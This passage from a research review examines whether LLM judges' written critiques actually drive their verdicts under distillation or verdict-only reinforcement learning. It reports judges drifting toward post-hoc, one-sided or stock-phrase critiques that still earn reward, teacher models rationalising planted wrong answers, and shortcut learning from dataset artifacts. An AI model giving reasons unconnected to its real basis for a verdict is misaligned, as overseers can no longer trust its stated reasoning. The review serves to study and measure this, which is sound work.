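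Because of the division, the size of the rewards doesn't matter when a group contains only two reward values. Rewards of 1 and −1 give the same +0.58 and −1.73 as rewards of 1 and 0. Yet when Whitehouse and colleagues gave J1 a negative reward for wrong verdicts, its score on JudgeBench rose from 42.0% to 44.9%, and its score on a set of requests with several constraints fell from 48.3% to 42.0%. If their update includes the division, most of both changes must be due to chance, and other gaps of a few points between versions of J1 could be too.

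### What the reward leaves open

Sun and colleagues express the indifference to critiques formally. Let x be the request and the two answers, c the critique, v the verdict and v* the recorded preference. The probability that the judge writes a given critique and verdict is a product of two factors:

p(c, v | x) = p(v | x) × p(c | x, v)

With a reward of 1 or 0 for the verdict, the expected reward is

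R = p(v* | x)

averaged over the training pairs. The second factor, the distribution of critiques given the verdict, doesn't appear in R. A judge could replace all its critiques with stock phrases and, as long as its verdicts stayed the same, lose no reward. Sun and colleagues conclude that training should also assess the critique.

The drift penalty influences which critiques the judge ends up with. By a standard result, if the penalty is a KL penalty of weight β, the ideal trained model multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here the reward depends only on the verdict, so the probabilities of all outputs with the right verdict are multiplied by the same number. Among those outputs, each critique therefore keeps the share it had before training.

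Suppose that, on the pair of summaries, half the starting judge's critiques count the words and half praise the style. The judge picks A, the correct choice, after 90% of the first kind and 60% of the second. It is right 75% of the time (0.45 + 0.30), and 60% of its right outputs count the words. With a small penalty, the ideal trained judge picks A almost every time, and 60% of all its critiques now count the words. It picks A even after critiques that used to lead it to B, so its verdict on this pair no longer depends on its critique.

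### When the verdict needs the critique

The ideal judge in this calculation can attach the right verdict to any critique, but a real judge can do that only if it can work out the right verdict without the critique. The best reply to Sun and colleagues depends on this difference.

Suppose instead that the judge cannot tell at a glance how long the summaries are. It is right 90% of the time after counting the words and 60% after praising the style, and training cannot change either figure. If q is the share of critiques that count the words, its accuracy is

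0.9q + 0.6(1 − q)

The judge can earn more reward only by raising q, and the reward is highest when every critique counts the words. The reward is based only on the verdict, but it still favours critiques that help the judge reach the correct one.

Reinforcement learning also avoids exposure bias, the mismatch between training and use described in the previous section, because the judge gives its verdicts after its own critiques during training too. If it writes that A has 64 words and wrongly picks B as a result, it gets no reward. This pushes it to count more carefully, but pushes it just as much to ignore the count if it can reach the right verdict some other way.

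Chen, Li and colleagues add a formal argument that reward discourages shortcuts more than imitation does. Suppose choosing the longer answer gives the right verdict in 98% of a teacher's examples but in only 85% of all pairs. This can happen if developers discard the examples the teacher got wrong, as Auto-J's developers did, and the shortcut fails mostly on those. A student that copies the remaining examples loses only 2 points of accuracy by using the shortcut, while a judge rewarded on all pairs loses 15. The arithmetic is sound, but the benefit comes from the unfiltered pairs rather than the reward itself. The proof also covers only verdicts, so it doesn't show that a judge without the shortcut writes better critiques.

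Researchers can estimate how much a judge needs its critique by training a second judge to give only the verdict. Three projects did this, including *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), which introduces a judge called RRM. The scores are out of 100 and come from different tests, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Judge and test | With written reasoning | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|
| StepWiser 1.5B, finding the first wrong step | 36.2 | 34.3 |
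| StepWiser 7B, the same | 60.5 | 47.9 |
| RRM 32B, reasoning questions | 98.3 | 90.9 |
| RRM 32B, hard chat questions | 81.1 | 85.1 |
| RM-R1 32B, RewardBench (a mixed set) | 91.4 | 90.9 |
| RM-R1 32B, RMB (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 73.0 | 65.9 |

The reply looks strong for mathematics and similar tasks, at least with larger models. The 7B StepWiser gains 12.6 points from writing its reasoning, so it has a clear incentive to write helpful reasoning. On hard chat questions, RRM does better without reasoning, and on RewardBench, RM-R1 gains only half a point from it. The incentive there is weak or absent, and critiques of almost any quality could earn the judge nearly the same reward. These results are averages, however, and a judge may still need its critique on some chat questions.

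Flaws in the training data can remove the incentive. Chen, Li and colleagues found that in about 30% of a popular preference dataset, only the rejected answers contained a certain formatting marker, so they removed those pairs. A judge trained on them could have earned the full reward by looking for the marker, whatever its critique said. Under one of the labelling methods Xiong and colleagues used, 70% of the steps counted as correct, so a judge could do well by nearly always answering "correct". Even with another method, where the split was 56.5% to 43.5%, balancing the labels raised the 7B judge's score from 47.9 to 60.5.

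A critique that helps the judge may still be unsound or leave things out. If false claims about invented figures happened to accompany right verdicts in the training pairs, the reward would favour those claims. If the recorded preferences favour answers with an expert's name attached, as GPT-4's scores might, the reward favours a judge that is influenced by the name, and it gives nothing extra for admitting that influence. The reply therefore gives more reason to expect causal reliance than soundness, and hardly any reason to expect disclosure.

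### Does it make judges more accurate?

Developers chose reinforcement learning mainly for accuracy. Chen, Hu and colleagues started from the finding that fine-tuning helps less on tasks that need more reasoning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B as a judge and measured its improvement in five domains, such as office work and entertainment. The improvement shrank by about 4 points of F1 (a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall) for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of questions that required reasoning. But with only five domains, a correlation at least this strong (R² = 0.53) would arise by chance about one time in six.

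The direct comparison between JudgeLRM and the fine-tuned judge is better evidence, since both started from the same model and used the same training set. On 1,000 pairs labelled by people, the untrained 7B model had an F1 of 59.8, the fine-tuned judge 68.0 and JudgeLRM 75.1. On pairs labelled by GPT-4, where imitating GPT-4 should help most, the fine-tuned judge had 83.1 and JudgeLRM 84.7. The comparison may not isolate the effect of reward, though. The training set comes from JudgeLM, whose judges give their scores before any explanation. If the fine-tuned judge kept that order, it could not use written reasoning to choose its scores, while JudgeLRM could.

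Whitehouse and colleagues compared J1 with distilled Llama models, which had learned to reason by copying DeepSeek-R1. J1 did better on all six test sets at both sizes, by 0.2 to 14.7 points. With 70 billion parameters, J1 was right in both answer orders on 60.0% of JudgeBench pairs, against 46.0% for the distilled model and 48.6% for the original Llama. DeepSeek-R1 itself, which is much larger, got 68.9%. J1 and the distilled model had the same starting point, according to Whitehouse and colleagues, but the distilled model had copied 800,000 general reasoning traces, while J1 had trained on 22,000 judging tasks. Training for judging therefore worked better than general training in reasoning, but the comparison didn't test J1 against a Llama that had copied DeepSeek-R1's critiques of the same 22,000 pairs.

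J1's training pairs came from an earlier judge, EvalPlanner, which had used them to learn to prefer some stored outputs over others. At 70 billion parameters, J1 scored 60.0% on JudgeBench and EvalPlanner scored 56.6%, but EvalPlanner was half a point ahead on RewardBench. These gaps are small compared with the differences between J1's own versions.

StepWiser tests more cleanly whether learning from fresh outputs helps the judge. To label a step, Xiong and colleagues had a model finish the solution 16 times from just before the step and 16 times from just after it, and checked how the success rate changed. They then trained the 1.5B judge both online and offline. The online judge kept writing new critiques and received a reward of 1 for each verdict that matched the label. The offline judge was fine-tuned on a fixed collection of outputs selected by rejection sampling, which normally keeps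 a model's own best attempts. The online judge scored 36.2. The offline judge scored 23.1, slightly below a fine-tuned judge that wrote no reasoning (24.1).

Both versions had the same base model and wrote reasoning before the verdict, so the 13-point gap is good evidence that learning from fresh outputs helps. The offline judge learned by imitation, but not from a stronger model's critiques, which might have taught it more. The amount of training and the variety of critiques also differed. The gap is therefore weak evidence of how StepWiser would compare with a judge distilled from a strong teacher.

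### Reward on top of distillation

Several judges that developers describe as trained by reinforcement learning, including RM-R1 and RRM, began as distilled models. Whitehouse and colleagues report that another, DeepSeek-GRM, first learned from about 1.27 million examples of judging.

RM-R1 is prompted to classify each request as chat or reasoning. For a chat request, it writes weighted criteria and compares the answers against them. For a reasoning question, it first solves the problem itself. Chen, Li and colleagues first trained three of RM-R1's six versions, those built on general Qwen2.5 models, to imitate about 8,700 traces in this format. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted the traces, but about a quarter reached the wrong verdict. OpenAI's o3 rewrote those after being given the right verdict, so they are label-conditioned critiques, like those GPT-4 wrote for Prometheus. The three versions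 then trained by reinforcement learning with GRPO on 64,000 pairs, with a reward of 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The other three, built on models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, went straight to reinforcement learning.

RRM uses the same reward on about 420,000 pairs. Some of the labels come from an existing preference dataset, some from GPT-4o, and the rest from programs that check answers against known solutions. RRM was not trained to imitate a teacher's critiques, but it starts from Qwen models that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1.

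| Judge | Starting point for reinforcement learning | Source of the right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| J1 | general Llama models | the way each pair was made |
| JudgeLRM | general Qwen2.5 models | GPT-4's scores |
| StepWiser | Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned to divide their solutions into steps | success rates of continued solutions |
| RM-R1 | Qwen2.5 models that had copied judging traces, or models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | existing preference datasets |
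| RRM | Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | preference data, GPT-4o and answer checks |

Reinforcement learning seems to account for most of the improvement in Chen, Li and colleagues' judge, although they conclude that it is not enough alone. On RewardBench, the untrained 32B model scored 85.8. Reinforcement learning with a plain prompt raised this to 89.5, and a more detailed prompt raised it to 90.8. Copying the teachers' traces before reinforcement learning raised it to 91.4. Copying the traces without any reinforcement learning gave 89.0. This is the closest any of these projects comes to a direct comparison of imitation and reward, but the imitation used about 9,000 examples and the reinforcement learning used many times more.

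The starting point may affect the critiques more than it affects accuracy. In the versions of RM-R1 that copied judging traces, the drift penalty measures distance from a judge that had already learned to write like Claude and o3. Where the reward doesn't distinguish between critiques, the penalty favours the kind that judge already wrote. If these versions' critiques prove sound, or omit what influenced the verdict, the cause could as easily be the copied traces as the reward.

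## Does copying a teacher's critiques disconnect them from the student's verdict?

RM-R1 and several other judges trained by reinforcement learning first learned by copying a teacher, so a weakness in copied critiques could affect both kinds of judge. The main objection to copying, raised earlier, is that a student may not need its critique if it can predict the verdict from the request and the answers alone. The verdict would then lack causal reliance on the critique.

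### When would a student skip the critique?

The claim that copying disconnects critiques from verdicts concerns the last term of the fine-tuning loss, −log p(v | x, c), which measures how well the student predicts the verdict v from the input x and the teacher's critique c. The student can lower this term by using x, c or both, and which it learns to use depends on how much information each gives about v.

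Suppose a student can find the right verdict from x alone in 75% of cases, with confidence that matches that rate, and the teacher's critique reveals the verdict in 98% of cases. The student's loss on the verdict averages 0.56 without the critique and 0.10 with it, so training clearly favours using the critique. But if the student can reach 98% from x alone, using the critique doesn't lower the loss. The same is true if the critique is too vague to reveal more than x does. The charge that copying disconnects critiques from the verdict should therefore apply most to strong students, easy examples and vague critiques.

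A student's verdict can also depend on its critique only trivially. If the student writes early on that "this answer deserves a 2", it only has to copy the 2 at the end, but it may have chosen that number before writing anything. This is more likely when the teacher knows the verdict in advance, because the teacher's critique can then take a side in its first sentence. To predict that sentence well, the student also has to take a side before it has examined anything in writing.

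### SCOTT's diagnosis

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) made this charge about question-answering models in *SCOTT* and proposed a remedy. (They are a different group from Shepherd's developers.) They used four sets of questions that require outside knowledge, two with yes/no or true/false answers and two with five or eight options. The teacher was GPT-NeoX, an open 20-billion-parameter model. It received each question with the correct answer and wrote an explanation, so the explanations were label-conditioned. The student, a 3-billion-parameter T5 model, learned to write the explanation and then the answer.

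Wang and colleagues found problems in both the teacher and the student. Of 100 GPT-3 explanations they read, 42% gave no information beyond the question and 37% did not support the answer. A student trained on such text learns only a weak link between explanation and answer. Datasets of this kind also contain accidental patterns that link questions to answers, which the student can use to predict the answer without any explanation.

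To get better explanations, they changed how the teacher picks each word, using a technique called contrastive decoding. The teacher computes two probabilities for each possible next token t, one after seeing the correct answer a* and one after seeing a wrong answer a′. It then picks the token with the highest value of

log P(t | a*) + log [P(t | a*) / P(t | a′)]

Suppose one token has a probability of 0.5 whichever answer the teacher saw, which gives it a score of −0.69. Another has a probability of 0.3 with the correct answer and 0.1 with the wrong one, which gives it a score of −0.11. Ordinary decoding picks the first token because it is more likely, while contrastive decoding picks the second because it is three times as likely with the correct answer as with the wrong one.

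One question was whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries. With ordinary decoding, the teacher wrote that the back is part of the body and not a fruit. With contrastive decoding, it wrote that the spine supports the body, so a person with back pain could not pick strawberries. In a sample of 100 questions, annotators found that 48% of the ordinary explanations supported the answer, compared with 63% of the contrastive ones, though the annotators agreed only moderately.

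### Training on explanations for wrong answers

Even with better explanations, the student's answer may still not depend on them. Wang and colleagues therefore added a second kind of training example. They presented a wrong answer to the teacher as correct and had it write an explanation for that answer. They then trained the student to give the wrong answer when shown the question and this explanation. The loss covered only the answer, so the student did not learn to write misleading explanations. The same question now appeared with different answers, and the explanation showed which one to give.

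A keyword at the start of each example weakens this design, because it told the student whether the example was ordinary or counterfactual. On a yes/no question, the student could work out the correct answer from the question alone and reverse it whenever it saw the counterfactual keyword. Only questions with more options, where the wrong answer was chosen at random, required it to read the explanation.

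The training still seems to have made the students' answers depend more on their explanations. Wang and colleagues replaced half of the tokens in each student's explanations with random ones and measured how much its accuracy fell. A student trained on explanations written by people lost as little as 1.1 percentage points on the five-option questions, so its answers depended little on what it wrote. Accuracy fell more for students trained on contrastive explanations than for those trained on ordinary ones, and adding counterfactual examples made it fall further. When the students were given better explanations, written by a teacher that knew the correct answer, their accuracy rose, and it rose most after counterfactual training. With their own unaltered explanations, the students were about equally accurate under all the training methods.

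These tests show that the answer depends on the text before it, but not which part of that text matters. Random tokens damage both the reasons and the conclusion. The better explanations often end by stating the correct answer, so a student could improve just by copying the last sentence.

Wang and colleagues' main measure of faithfulness is how much the student's explanation improves a second model's guesses of the student's answer. A post-hoc explanation would also improve the guesses, so this measures whether the explanation and the answer agree, not whether one caused the other.

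The results partly fit the argument about the loss. Larger students were more accurate but scored lower on the guessing measure, as expected if they can answer more questions without help. The results on how well the explanations revealed the answer fit the argument less well. The teacher's ordinary explanations were a poorer guide to the correct answer than the human ones, yet students trained on model-generated explanations gained more from improved explanations than the student trained on human ones.

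The same remedy could be applied to a judge. For the two summaries with a 50-word limit, the teacher would also write a critique favouring B, perhaps claiming that A has 64 words, and the student would learn to pick B after reading it. This should raise causal reliance but would not improve soundness, because the judge would learn to follow a miscount as readily as a correct count. It also would not teach the judge to mention an expert label.

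The training data for the older judges, Prometheus and Auto-J, blocked some simple shortcuts. Prometheus was trained on five differently scored answers to each request, so the request alone didn't predict the score. Auto-J's data included copies with the answers swapped, so their position didn't predict the verdict. But the answers still contained clues such as length and formatting, and neither training method forced the student to base its verdict on the critique.

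### Judges that write no critique

If critiques do little for the verdict, a model that writes none should judge about as well. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, came closest to testing this on judges of the Prometheus generation. For each of four judges, they trained three models of their own on that judge's training data. Two were classifiers, which output a score or a choice directly and write no text. One was built on Vicuna, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, and the other on DeBERTa, a model 20 times smaller. The third model, also built on Vicuna, wrote its verdict as text.

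We can learn nothing about critiques from two of the four judges in the comparison, JudgeLM and PandaLM (a similar judge trained on labels from GPT-3.5), because they give their verdict first. They did this even when Huang and colleagues asked them to explain first. The other two judges, Prometheus and Auto-J, write the critique first.

| Model | Critique before the verdict? | Prometheus test: correlation with the assigned scores | Auto-J test: agreement with people |
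|---|---|---|---|
| The released judge, 13B | yes | 0.864 | 53.6% |
| Vicuna 7B, verdict as text | not stated | 0.826 | 47.6% |
| Vicuna 7B, classifier | no | 0.846 | 46.8% |
| DeBERTa, classifier | no | 0.835 | 31.7% |

On the Prometheus test, the critiques helped very little. The released judge led a far smaller model that cannot write text by 0.029, and the judge's larger size could explain that lead. On a second part of the test, with material further from the training data, the lead was slightly larger (0.869 against 0.813).

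The Auto-J test is not a clear counterexample, because DeBERTa's 22-point gap behind Auto-J is mostly not about critiques. DeBERTa accepts only 512 tokens, and Huang and colleagues suggest that many of the test examples are longer. The Vicuna classifier, which accepts 2,048 tokens, recovers 15 of the 22 points. The remaining gap of about 7 points may or may not be about critiques, since Auto-J is also nearly twice the classifier's size and has a newer base model. The classifier is less than one point behind the other Vicuna model, which had the same size, prompts and training settings.

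Huang and colleagues also compared the two Vicuna models' verdicts and found that their scores on the Prometheus test correlated at 0.96. If their errors were unrelated, two models this accurate would correlate at only about 0.70 (0.826 × 0.846). They must therefore share many of their errors, perhaps because some answers were assigned scores that don't fit them and both models miss in the same direction. The paper doesn't say whether the text-producing model wrote critiques or just printed the score. If it wrote critiques, the result would be striking, because hundreds of words of reasoning would have left the scores almost unchanged.

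The fine-tuned judges seemed to rely on surface clues. On the four adversarial parts of LLMBar, where the worse answer looks better, Auto-J was right on 21 to 47% of pairs and a 7B version of Prometheus on 17 to 33%, compared with 64 to 77% for GPT-4. Huang and colleagues conclude that a fine-tuned judge is essentially a classifier for one task. They add that telling Auto-J and Prometheus to assess a single aspect, such as factual accuracy, hardly changed their performance.

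Equal accuracy suggests that the critique doesn't affect the verdict, because it shows that a judge can reach the verdict without one, but it doesn't prove that a particular judge ignores its critique. As critiques 1 and 2 in the earlier example showed, two judges can pick the same summary for the same stated reason when only one of them depends on its critique. A gap in accuracy wouldn't prove that a judge depends on its critique, because learning to predict critiques could teach a model to notice more about the answers. That would improve its verdicts even if it ignored its own critiques when judging, which may be why Prometheus performed worse in its developers' own tests when trained without critiques.

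### When the teacher knows the answer

A label-conditioned teacher is given the verdict and then generates reasons for it. Two experiments from 2026 examine how this affects the reasoning, though neither involves judges that choose between answers.

Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, trained models to predict the outcome of Chinese criminal cases, including the charge and the length of the sentence. Their teacher, a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters, saw the facts of each case and the actual judgment. When it could choose the order, it gave the outcome first and then justified it. Kang and colleagues therefore told it to go from the facts to the law, then to the charge, and then to the sentence. They trained one student on each type of explanation, then used reinforcement learning with a reward that scored both the reasoning and the outcome.

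To test the students, people with legal training changed one decisive fact, such as the quantity of drugs, in each of 500 cases. The student of the teacher that reasoned forward changed its prediction in the legally expected direction in 83% of cases, compared with 60% for the student of the answer-first teacher. With 500 cases, a gap this wide can't be due to chance in which cases were chosen.

Both figures come from after reinforcement learning, so the effect of copying alone is uncertain. Before reinforcement learning, the student that copied forward explanations scored 61%. Kang and colleagues don't report the other student's score at that stage, but its score afterward was no higher than 61%.

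The test also changed the facts of the case but not the explanations. A classifier that writes nothing could pass it, so Kang and colleagues go too far when they take the result as evidence that the written reasoning drives the prediction. The result does show that the order of a teacher's reasoning can affect how closely the student's predictions follow the facts. Both teachers knew the judgment, so knowing the answer seems to do less harm than starting from it. This is mildly reassuring about Prometheus, whose training critiques give the score at the end, although GPT-4 could still have taken a side in the first sentence.

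Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *One Student, Many Teachers*, measured how readily a teacher defends an answer it has been given. The teacher, a small Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, received multiple-choice questions along with the answers. They replaced the correct answer with a random wrong one and let the teacher reason. It chose that wrong answer on 59% of 44 science questions and 63% of 40 biology questions, roughly four times the rate expected by chance. In one case, they changed the answer in the prompt from C to A, and the teacher argued that A was correct and that this ruled out the other options.

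A second teacher had learned the subject from examples. Because it received no answer in its prompt, it inevitably gave the substituted answer about as often as chance would predict. Only the first teacher's result is informative, and it comes from just 84 questions and one small model.

Ma and colleagues argue that a student inherits its teacher's tendency to justify a fixed answer, but they measured that tendency only in the teacher. Their own method also relies partly on reasoning written by a larger model that saw the correct answers first. They used this reasoning for two of their four subjects, where the original training data had no real reasoning, because a student whose teacher had trained on bare answers tended just to restate the answer.

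For judges, the danger depends on how reliable the labels are. If a recorded preference is wrong, a teacher given that preference may well write a convincing critique in favour of the worse answer. The student then learns from a critique that is unsound but agrees with its verdict. Auto-J's filtered comparisons largely avoid this problem, but the RM-R1 traces that o3 rewrote to reach the recorded verdict could have it.

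### Fine-tuned judges are more consistent

Copying a teacher does make the verdicts less dependent on the order of the answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (December 2025) compares six fine-tuned judges with the models they were built on. The test has 650 questions with six answers each, and the judge compares every pair of answers in both orders. In the harder version, all six answers come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they are similar in quality. The table gives the share of those pairs on which the verdict changed with the order, including changes between picking an answer and calling a tie.

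| Base model | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on critiques | Trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 68.7% | 49.0% (M-Prometheus) | 75.7% (JudgeLRM) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.5% | 52.8% (M-Prometheus) | 64.3% (JudgeLRM) |
| Mistral 7B | 76.5% | 59.2% (Prometheus 2) | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 44.0% (Skywork critic) | – |

All four judges trained on critiques became more consistent. They also made fewer contradictory choices across a set of answers, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. JudgeLRM, the outcome-trained judge, improved less at 7B and got worse at 3B. The paper suggests that the smaller model picked up flaws in its training data, but does not test this. M-Prometheus and JudgeLRM trained on different data, so the difference between them can't be attributed to imitation or reward alone.

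This is good evidence against the idea that copying produces only the appearance of judging. It doesn't show that the critiques affect the verdicts, because a judge that ignores its critique can be perfectly consistent. Such a judge might even be more consistent than one that uses its critique, since random variation in the critiques can change the verdict. The fine-tuned judges also remain unreliable on close pairs. The same test gave a rate of 25% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for pairs of human annotators who saw the answers in opposite orders.

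The paper's experiments on reasoning are more relevant to the charge. When the judge wrote one set of criteria per question and reused it for every pair, order changes became 16% less common, so text written before the verdict can influence it. Without an explanation, Qwen3-30B's consistency fell by about 52% on the harder pairs, while DeepSeek-V3 remained consistent. These are general-purpose models, so the result may not apply to distilled judges. But it resembles SCOTT's result with larger students, since in both cases the models that judge better without reasoning seem to need it less.

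### How well established is the charge?

A judge trained on short critiques may learn to reach its verdicts without using them, but this has not been shown for Prometheus or Auto-J. SCOTT showed that a student can learn to write explanations and then largely ignore them, and Huang and colleagues showed that the Prometheus data can be learned almost as well without critiques. Neither study altered a released judge's critiques to see whether its verdicts changed.

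The Prometheus data would suit such an experiment, because each request comes with five answers and five critiques. An experimenter could give Prometheus the answer meant to score 5 with the critique of the answer meant to score 2, after deleting the critique's closing sentence, which states the score. A score of 2 would mean that the reasons in the critique were influencing the score, while a 5 would mean that the critique was not affecting it. Because Prometheus would not have written that critique, a further test would have to cut off its own critiques at different points to find where the score stops changing.

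The argument that copying disconnects critiques from verdicts is weaker for long reasoning traces, though none of these studies tested it on a judge that had copied such traces. On difficult mathematics or code, a student often can't find the verdict from the answers alone, so it has more to gain from using the trace. Many traces also reach their conclusion late, after trying and dropping other ideas, which gives the student less reason to settle on a verdict at the start. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that distilled reasoning models often change their answers while reasoning, which would be hard to explain if the reasoning had no effect on the answer. These advantages largely disappear on easy pairs, where the student may know the verdict from the outset and can copy a phrase such as "let me check" without checking anything.

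## What happens to the critiques of a judge rewarded only for its verdicts?

Rewarding a judge for correct verdicts encourages useful critiques only when the judge needs them to reach the verdict. Two papers from February 2026 trained judges with such a reward and then examined their critiques.

A right verdict is weak evidence of good reasons, since a judge that chooses between two answers is right half the time by guessing. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared judging with mathematics. On 500 mathematics problems, models rarely reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. The judging test used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people compared two answers and wrote down their reasons. A critique counted as flawed if its main arguments had too little in common with the human ones. Flawed critiques accompanied 26% of Gemini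 2.5 Pro's right verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a 7B version of RM-R1.

### Matching a judge's reasons to human reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, built a more detailed test from the same dataset. (Below, "Wang and colleagues" means this group, and the previous group is called RM-NLHF, after its method. Neither group developed SCOTT or Shepherd.) For each of 1,000 pairs, GPT-5 split the annotators' comments into items that each stated one concrete fault. It dropped vague remarks and merged duplicates, leaving three to seven items per pair. The researchers read 93 of these lists and found them true to the original comments. They made a second test from 207 pairs of creative writing, with different annotators.

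The judge lists five reasons of its own and then gives its verdict. Another model scores how fully each of these reasons covers each human one, from 0 (absent, contradicted or too vague) to 1. Each of the judge's reasons can count towards only one human reason, and a program picks the pairing with the highest total. A broad remark such as "B ignores the instructions" therefore can't earn credit for several separate faults. The resulting measure, rationale consistency, is

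RC = average over all pairs of (total score of the best pairing / number of human reasons)

A judge that fully covers three of four human reasons scores 0.75 on that pair. The formula counts only the human reasons the judge found, so a false claim elsewhere in its list does not lower the score.

One pair resembles the earlier example of the two summaries. A user asked for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a "count limit 100". The human reasons were that Answer A never names the product, uses hashtags and runs over 100 characters, while Answer B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both correctly chose B. o3 checked the lengths and noticed both omissions, and scored 0.75. o3-mini gave B credit for labelling its advertisements "Under 100 Characters" and for using emoji, and scored 0. But the user never said whether the limit applied to characters or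 words, and Answer A has fewer than 100 words. A judge that took the limit to mean words would have lost credit for a reasonable interpretation.

Wang and colleagues tested 19 general models, and even the best covered only about 40% of the human reasons. Replacing the model that did the matching hardly changed the scores.

### Training on verdicts alone

Wang and colleagues then trained judges from two Qwen3 models, with 14 and 30 billion parameters, using GRPO on HelpSteer3. They trained two versions of each judge that differed only in the reward. One was rewarded only for the right verdict, while the other's reward also depended on its reasons. The last column below gives the share of each judge's reasons that DeepSeek-R1 labelled as praising one answer without comparing it with the other.

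| Judge | RC on HelpSteer3 | RC on creative writing | One-sided praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.251 | 0.239 | 17.8% |
| Rewarded for verdicts only | 0.211 | 0.168 | 62.0% |
| Rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 0.372 | 0.253 | 0.05% |

Both versions earned nearly the same reward for their verdicts throughout training, but the version rewarded only for its verdicts gave reasons that matched human ones less and less. Instead of citing evidence, it increasingly made expert-sounding claims without identifying where the problem was, such as "the code has a logical error", or general remarks, such as that one answer is more detailed.

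Wang and colleagues suggest that the judge often picks a winner first and then praises it, which would make its critiques post-hoc. But praise alone doesn't show that the judge had already picked a winner. In the example of the two summaries, critique 4 was one-sided praise ("A is plain and easy to follow"), and that praise did decide the verdict.

Some of the fall may come from the design of the test, because GPT-5 was instructed to keep only points about faults. "A keeps to the limit" may therefore match a human reason less well than "B breaks the limit", although both rest on the same word count. A judge that switched from criticism to praise could score lower even if it checked the answers as carefully as before. This probably does not explain the whole fall, because the score fell further on creative writing, where the human reasons that Wang and colleagues print as examples include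 strengths as well as faults.

The paper uses "deceptive alignment" to describe a judge that gives right verdicts for wrong reasons. In AI safety, the term usually describes a model that behaves as its trainers want during training so that it can pursue a different goal later. Wang and colleagues did not measure goals or intent, and a judge that had learned a shortcut would get the same scores.

The RM-NLHF paper also compares a verdict-only judge with one rewarded partly for its critiques. On the same pairs, the verdict-only judge used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs, and the other used 4,436. The verdict-only judge favoured words like "comprehensive" and "clear", while the other more often wrote "unusable" or "incorrect". The paper gives no count for the judge before training, so the verdict reward may have narrowed the judge's vocabulary, or the critique reward may have widened it.

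### Right verdicts without the decisive reason

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran a simpler test of whether the critique names the reason that decides the comparison. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for every pair of answers. For HelpSteer3, it merged the human annotators' comments. The other two test sets, RewardBench 2 and PPE, record only which answer is better, so Gemini received that verdict and wrote a label-conditioned critique explaining it.

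Gemini also did the grading. It picked out the decisive points in the reference, checked whether the judge's critique named them, and passed or failed the critique. Lai and colleagues call a right verdict with a failed critique spuriously correct, and they measure

spurious correctness = right verdicts with failed critiques / all right verdicts

If a judge is right on 100 pairs and names the decisive reason on 60 of them, its spurious correctness is 40%.

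The judges were Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, trained with PPO, the method from which GRPO was developed. One version got a reward of 1 for every correct verdict, and the other only for correct verdicts whose critiques also passed. The table shows spurious correctness, so lower is better.

| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 45.8% | 24.6% | 45.2% |
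| 8B, verdicts only | 44.6% | 25.9% | 47.4% |
| 8B, verdicts and reasons | 34.6% | 21.7% | 34.9% |
| 14B, before training | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| 14B, verdicts only | 46.9% | 29.0% | 45.7% |
| 14B, verdicts and reasons | 29.2% | 14.6% | 26.9% |

At 14B, training on verdicts alone made the critiques 7 to 9 points worse on all three sets, while the verdicts became slightly more accurate. At 8B, spurious correctness rose a little on two sets and fell by 1.2 points on HelpSteer3, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

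On RewardBench 2, the 8B judge arguably improved. Its accuracy rose from 82.7% to 89.2%, and the share of all pairs it got right while naming the decisive reason rose from 62.4% to 66.1%. Spurious correctness still went up because it is a share of right verdicts only, and the judge now got more pairs right without naming the reason. This can't explain the 14B judge's result there, because its accuracy barely moved (87.9% to 88.1%) while the share of all pairs it got right with the decisive reason fell from 70.2% to 62.5%.

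So verdict-only training doesn't always damage critiques. Lai and colleagues don't test why it damaged the larger model's critiques more. That model may rely on its written reasons less often. But they report only one judge of each kind at each size, so the difference between the sizes could be an accident of training.

The 32B RRM in their comparison was rewarded only for its verdicts during training. It had the highest spurious correctness of any judge they tested, at 59% on HelpSteer3, 37% on RewardBench 2 and 62% on PPE. They did not test the model RRM started from, so the problem may have existed before it was trained as a judge.

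### Both measures on the summary example

Suppose the annotators gave two reasons for preferring summary A: B breaks the word limit, which is the decisive reason, and B's bullets don't connect its points. The four critiques from the earlier table would then score as follows.

| Critique | RC | Names the decisive reason? | Causal reliance | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Gives both word counts, which decided the verdict | 0.5 | yes | yes | yes |
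| 2. Same words, but the judge had already settled on A | 0.5 | yes | no | yes |
| 3. Wrongly says that B gives a figure not in the article | 0 | no | yes | no |
| 4. Praises A as plain and easy to follow | 0 | no | yes | yes, weakly |

All four verdicts are right and two critiques fail, so spurious correctness is 50%. Both measures score critiques 1 and 2 the same because their text is identical. If training turned every critique like critique 1 into one like critique 2, the verdicts would stop depending on the critiques, but both scores would stay the same. Critiques 3 and 4 also score the same, although only critique 3 contains a false claim.

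A critique that gives a good reason can also score 0 if the annotators didn't mention that reason. For example, a judge might write that A opens with the article's main finding, which B leaves until its last bullet. This may be true and worth saying, but if no annotator mentioned it, the judge's verdict counts as spuriously correct.

### Rewarding reasons as well as verdicts

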